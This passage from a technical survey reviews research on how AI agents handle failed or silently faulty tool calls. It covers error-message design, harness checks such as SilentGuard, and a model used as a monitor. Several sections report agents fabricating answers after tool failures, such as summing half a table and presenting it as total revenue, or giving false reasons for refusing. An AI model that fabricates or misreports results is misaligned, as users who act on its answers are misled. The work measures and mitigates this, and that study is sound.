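When a service does report an error, the agent can recover only if it can work out what to do next. In the *SilentProbe* tests, all 113 of Monid's rejections named the faulty parameter and listed its permitted values. The 14 rejections from the vendors themselves contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". Li and colleagues argue that an agent can repair its call using the detailed messages but has to guess with the vendors' message, though they give no recovery rates for either.

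In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured recovery by making a tool call fail partway through a task, varying only the error message, and checking whether the agent completed that step. The five OpenAI models they tested could use only the service's own tools.

When the agent's own call contained the mistake, such as giving an amount of fuel as "40 gallons" where the tool required a number, the error message made little difference. The recovery rate after every message was within four percentage points of the rate after a bare "Operation failed." This does not contradict the argument for listing permitted values, because the agents could see what was wrong with these calls, but they could not tell from a call with `vice_president` that the service requires `vp`.

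The message mattered much more when the cause lay outside the call:

| Problem | Message | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | Cause only | 82% |
| Expired login | Cause and a terminal command to run | 45% |
| Expired login | Cause and the name of the login tool | 84% |
| Rate limit | "Operation failed." | 59% |
| Rate limit | Cause only | 5% |
| Rate limit | Cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
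| Rate limit | Cause and the name of the call to repeat | 88% |

The agents had no terminal, and many stopped when the message said to run a terminal command, even though they had a tool that could log them in. Recovery for GPT-6 Astra fell from 75% to 6%. Such advice is common because developers wrote it for other developers. Xu and Wu examined 150 popular servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of 67 suggestions about login problems, 62 were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page.

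A service can avoid this problem by naming one of its own tools in the message, and a harness can remove unusable advice before the model reads it. Recovery returned to 82% when a small model removed the terminal command. The rate-limit figures may be too optimistic because the test accepted a repeated call immediately, while a real service may enforce the wait.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent cannot fix some errors, such as a denied permission, and should stop and tell the user when one occurs.

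### Agents that fabricate after a tool fails

Agents are much more honest about a failure when the tool reports one. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance. They instructed the model in the prompt to base its answer on the tool's result, which was always unusable.

Overall, 14.1% of the answers either asserted a value that the result could not support or gave a false reason for refusing. When the tool's status was "error", the rate was zero. When the status was "ok", the rate was 45.3% if a placeholder such as `[REDACTED]` replaced the value, 23.3% if the value was corrupted, and 3.5% if the response ended before the value. The model seems to have been more likely to give a bad answer when something appeared where the value should be.

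A short instruction told the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, and this reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. A harness can read that line without interpreting the answer itself. But every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. The test did not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

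In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults while four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. The agents could often still complete their tasks another way. In 2,100 runs, they answered correctly in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and fabricated an answer in 17.3%.

Incomplete data caused the most fabrication, at 38.3%, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access to a file. In one case, the agent received only half the rows in a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. When data was incomplete or malformed, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

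The researchers also changed only the content of the faulty response, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. The fabrication rate was 35.2% when the response contained incomplete data and 16.0% when it contained a message that the data was unavailable. This is good evidence that the content affects whether an agent fabricates.

They then added a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor. After an error appeared, it reviewed each step and could tell the agent to change course. Before the agent submitted an answer, ordinary code checked whether the main figures appeared in the tools' output and recalculated simple totals. The monitor then checked whether the answer addressed the original question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

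| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated, incomplete data only | 38.3% | 32.1% |

The monitor helped least with incomplete data. Such data produces no error message, so the monitor did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The code could not detect the problem either, because if the agent received only half the rows, recalculating their sum gives the same wrong total.

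A prompt telling agents never to fabricate had a similar weakness. It lowered the overall fabrication rate to 13.7%, but the rate for incomplete data rose slightly, to 40%. An agent that does not know rows are missing has no reason to think it is fabricating.

### Withholding a suspect result

A harness can sometimes detect a wrong result by sending the service further requests. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) begins by measuring how often public research databases ignore part of a request. Of 15 services, 10 ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, for example, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Some services also ignored misspelt values or returned fewer records per page than requested, without reporting an error. Eleven of the 15 had at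 least one of these faults.

Their system, SilentGuard, checks counts with a simple identity. For any two conditions A and B,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of records that the service reports. Suppose that a catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. A working service reports 90 that passed and 30 that did not, which add up to 120. If the service ignores the quality filter, it reports 120 both times. The sum is 240, which does not match the 120 tumour samples, so at least one of the three counts must be wrong.

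The harness tests each condition this way and repeats the test if it fails. After a second failure, the harness removes the count from the response before the model reads it. It also rejects any final answer with a count that has not passed the test. If the agent keeps giving such counts, the harness reports that the count cannot be determined.

Dip and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, with local services and deliberately introduced faults. The test did not include the 15 public databases. The table gives averages for seven open-weight models.

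| Treatment of a count that fails the check | Wrong, with faults | Correct, without faults |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning by itself barely reduced wrong answers. It lowered the agents' average stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, but they usually gave the number anyway. Explicit permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the count kept every model's rate at or below 4%.

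Newer models also needed the check. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of runs with a fault. A warning reduced this rate to 11.3%, and withholding the count reduced it to zero.

SilentGuard achieves this mainly by abstaining. With faults present, 95.8% of its answers were that the count could not be determined, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Abstaining is better for a user than a wrong number but much less useful than a right one. The 1.7% figure applies only to the kinds of fault the check can detect. On six new kinds, tested without a model, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

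Dip and colleagues also had the harness recalculate suspect counts from other queries. In the 216 tests with the new faults, this gave 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, compared with 41 correct and 53 wrong for withholding. The harness also marked 49 wrong repairs as verified, and these, like the repaired SMILES strings, had lost the warning that something was wrong.

A simpler check, which compares the parameter names in a request with the service's published list, worked well on real services. Agents received documentation for nine public databases with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all of this gain came from the name check, which alone reduced wrong answers to 21.0%. The check happens before the request runs, and its error message lists the permitted names, so the agent can often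 correct the call instead of abstaining.

Checking parameter names against the list cannot catch a wrong value for a valid parameter. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, this check alone left every answer wrong. SilentGuard also sends the request again with a different value. If the count stays the same, the service has probably ignored the filter. This second check reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but correct answers made up only 2.9%.

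### Warning the agent and offering another tool

A warning can be useful if the agent has another way to get the data. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) learned rules from normal tool results, such as that a price is always positive. When a result broke a rule, their program left the result in place, added a warning and listed other tools that could do the same step. On a benchmark of tasks with hidden tool faults, this raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. A warning without the list of tools gave no measurable benefit.

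The same method helped little on SilentGuard's benchmark, where it left 72.2% of answers wrong. Unlike a negative price, a wrong count usually doesn't look wrong by itself. The learned rules flagged a result in only 3.5% of the runs with a faulty count.

Rules about a result's form and content can still prevent serious errors. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite an incident in which a deployed agent received a saved error page instead of the content it requested, and wrote a confident analysis based on it. Checking that the response had the expected structure might have caught the error page before the model read it.

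### What each check needs to know

The checks differ in the information they need, which also determines the errors they can detect.

| Check | What it needs | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Permitted names and values | `vice_president`, if the schema lists `vp` | A permitted value that is wrong for the task |
| Rules about results | Examples of normal results, or a description of them | A negative price | A plausible but wrong count |
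| Second query | A service that can answer related questions | A filter that the service ignores | A mistake that affects all the answers consistently |
| Comparison with the request | The user's intent | `used` for a certified pre-owned car | A detail that the user never stated |

A schema check is usually the best place to start, because it costs almost nothing and runs before the service does anything.

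SilentGuard sends two extra requests for each condition, so a search with three conditions needs six. The identity can fail even when the result is correct, if some records have no value for a field or the database changes between requests. Extra queries are suitable for reading data, but repeating a payment or a booking could do harm.

A second query also cannot expose a mistake that the service makes in both queries. If a search for `lung` also matches `lung-adjacent`, the service will count too many records for "lung" and too few for "not lung", but the two counts will still add up to the correct total.

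The agent's query can also be consistent but wrong. Dip and colleagues examined 60 wrong answers that remained in their test on real databases. In 14, the agent had dropped one of the two conditions from its final query. In 38, the service's counts were consistent, but the agent had written a different query from the one the task needed, for example by searching for plain words instead of using a field. Checking the identity would have caught only the remaining eight.

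Detecting these errors requires knowing what the user wanted, as with the restaurant order that put avocado on both bowls. A harness can help by showing the filters used in the call beside the answer. A person who asked for certified pre-owned cars could then see "condition: used" above the 21 results and notice the substitution before choosing a car.
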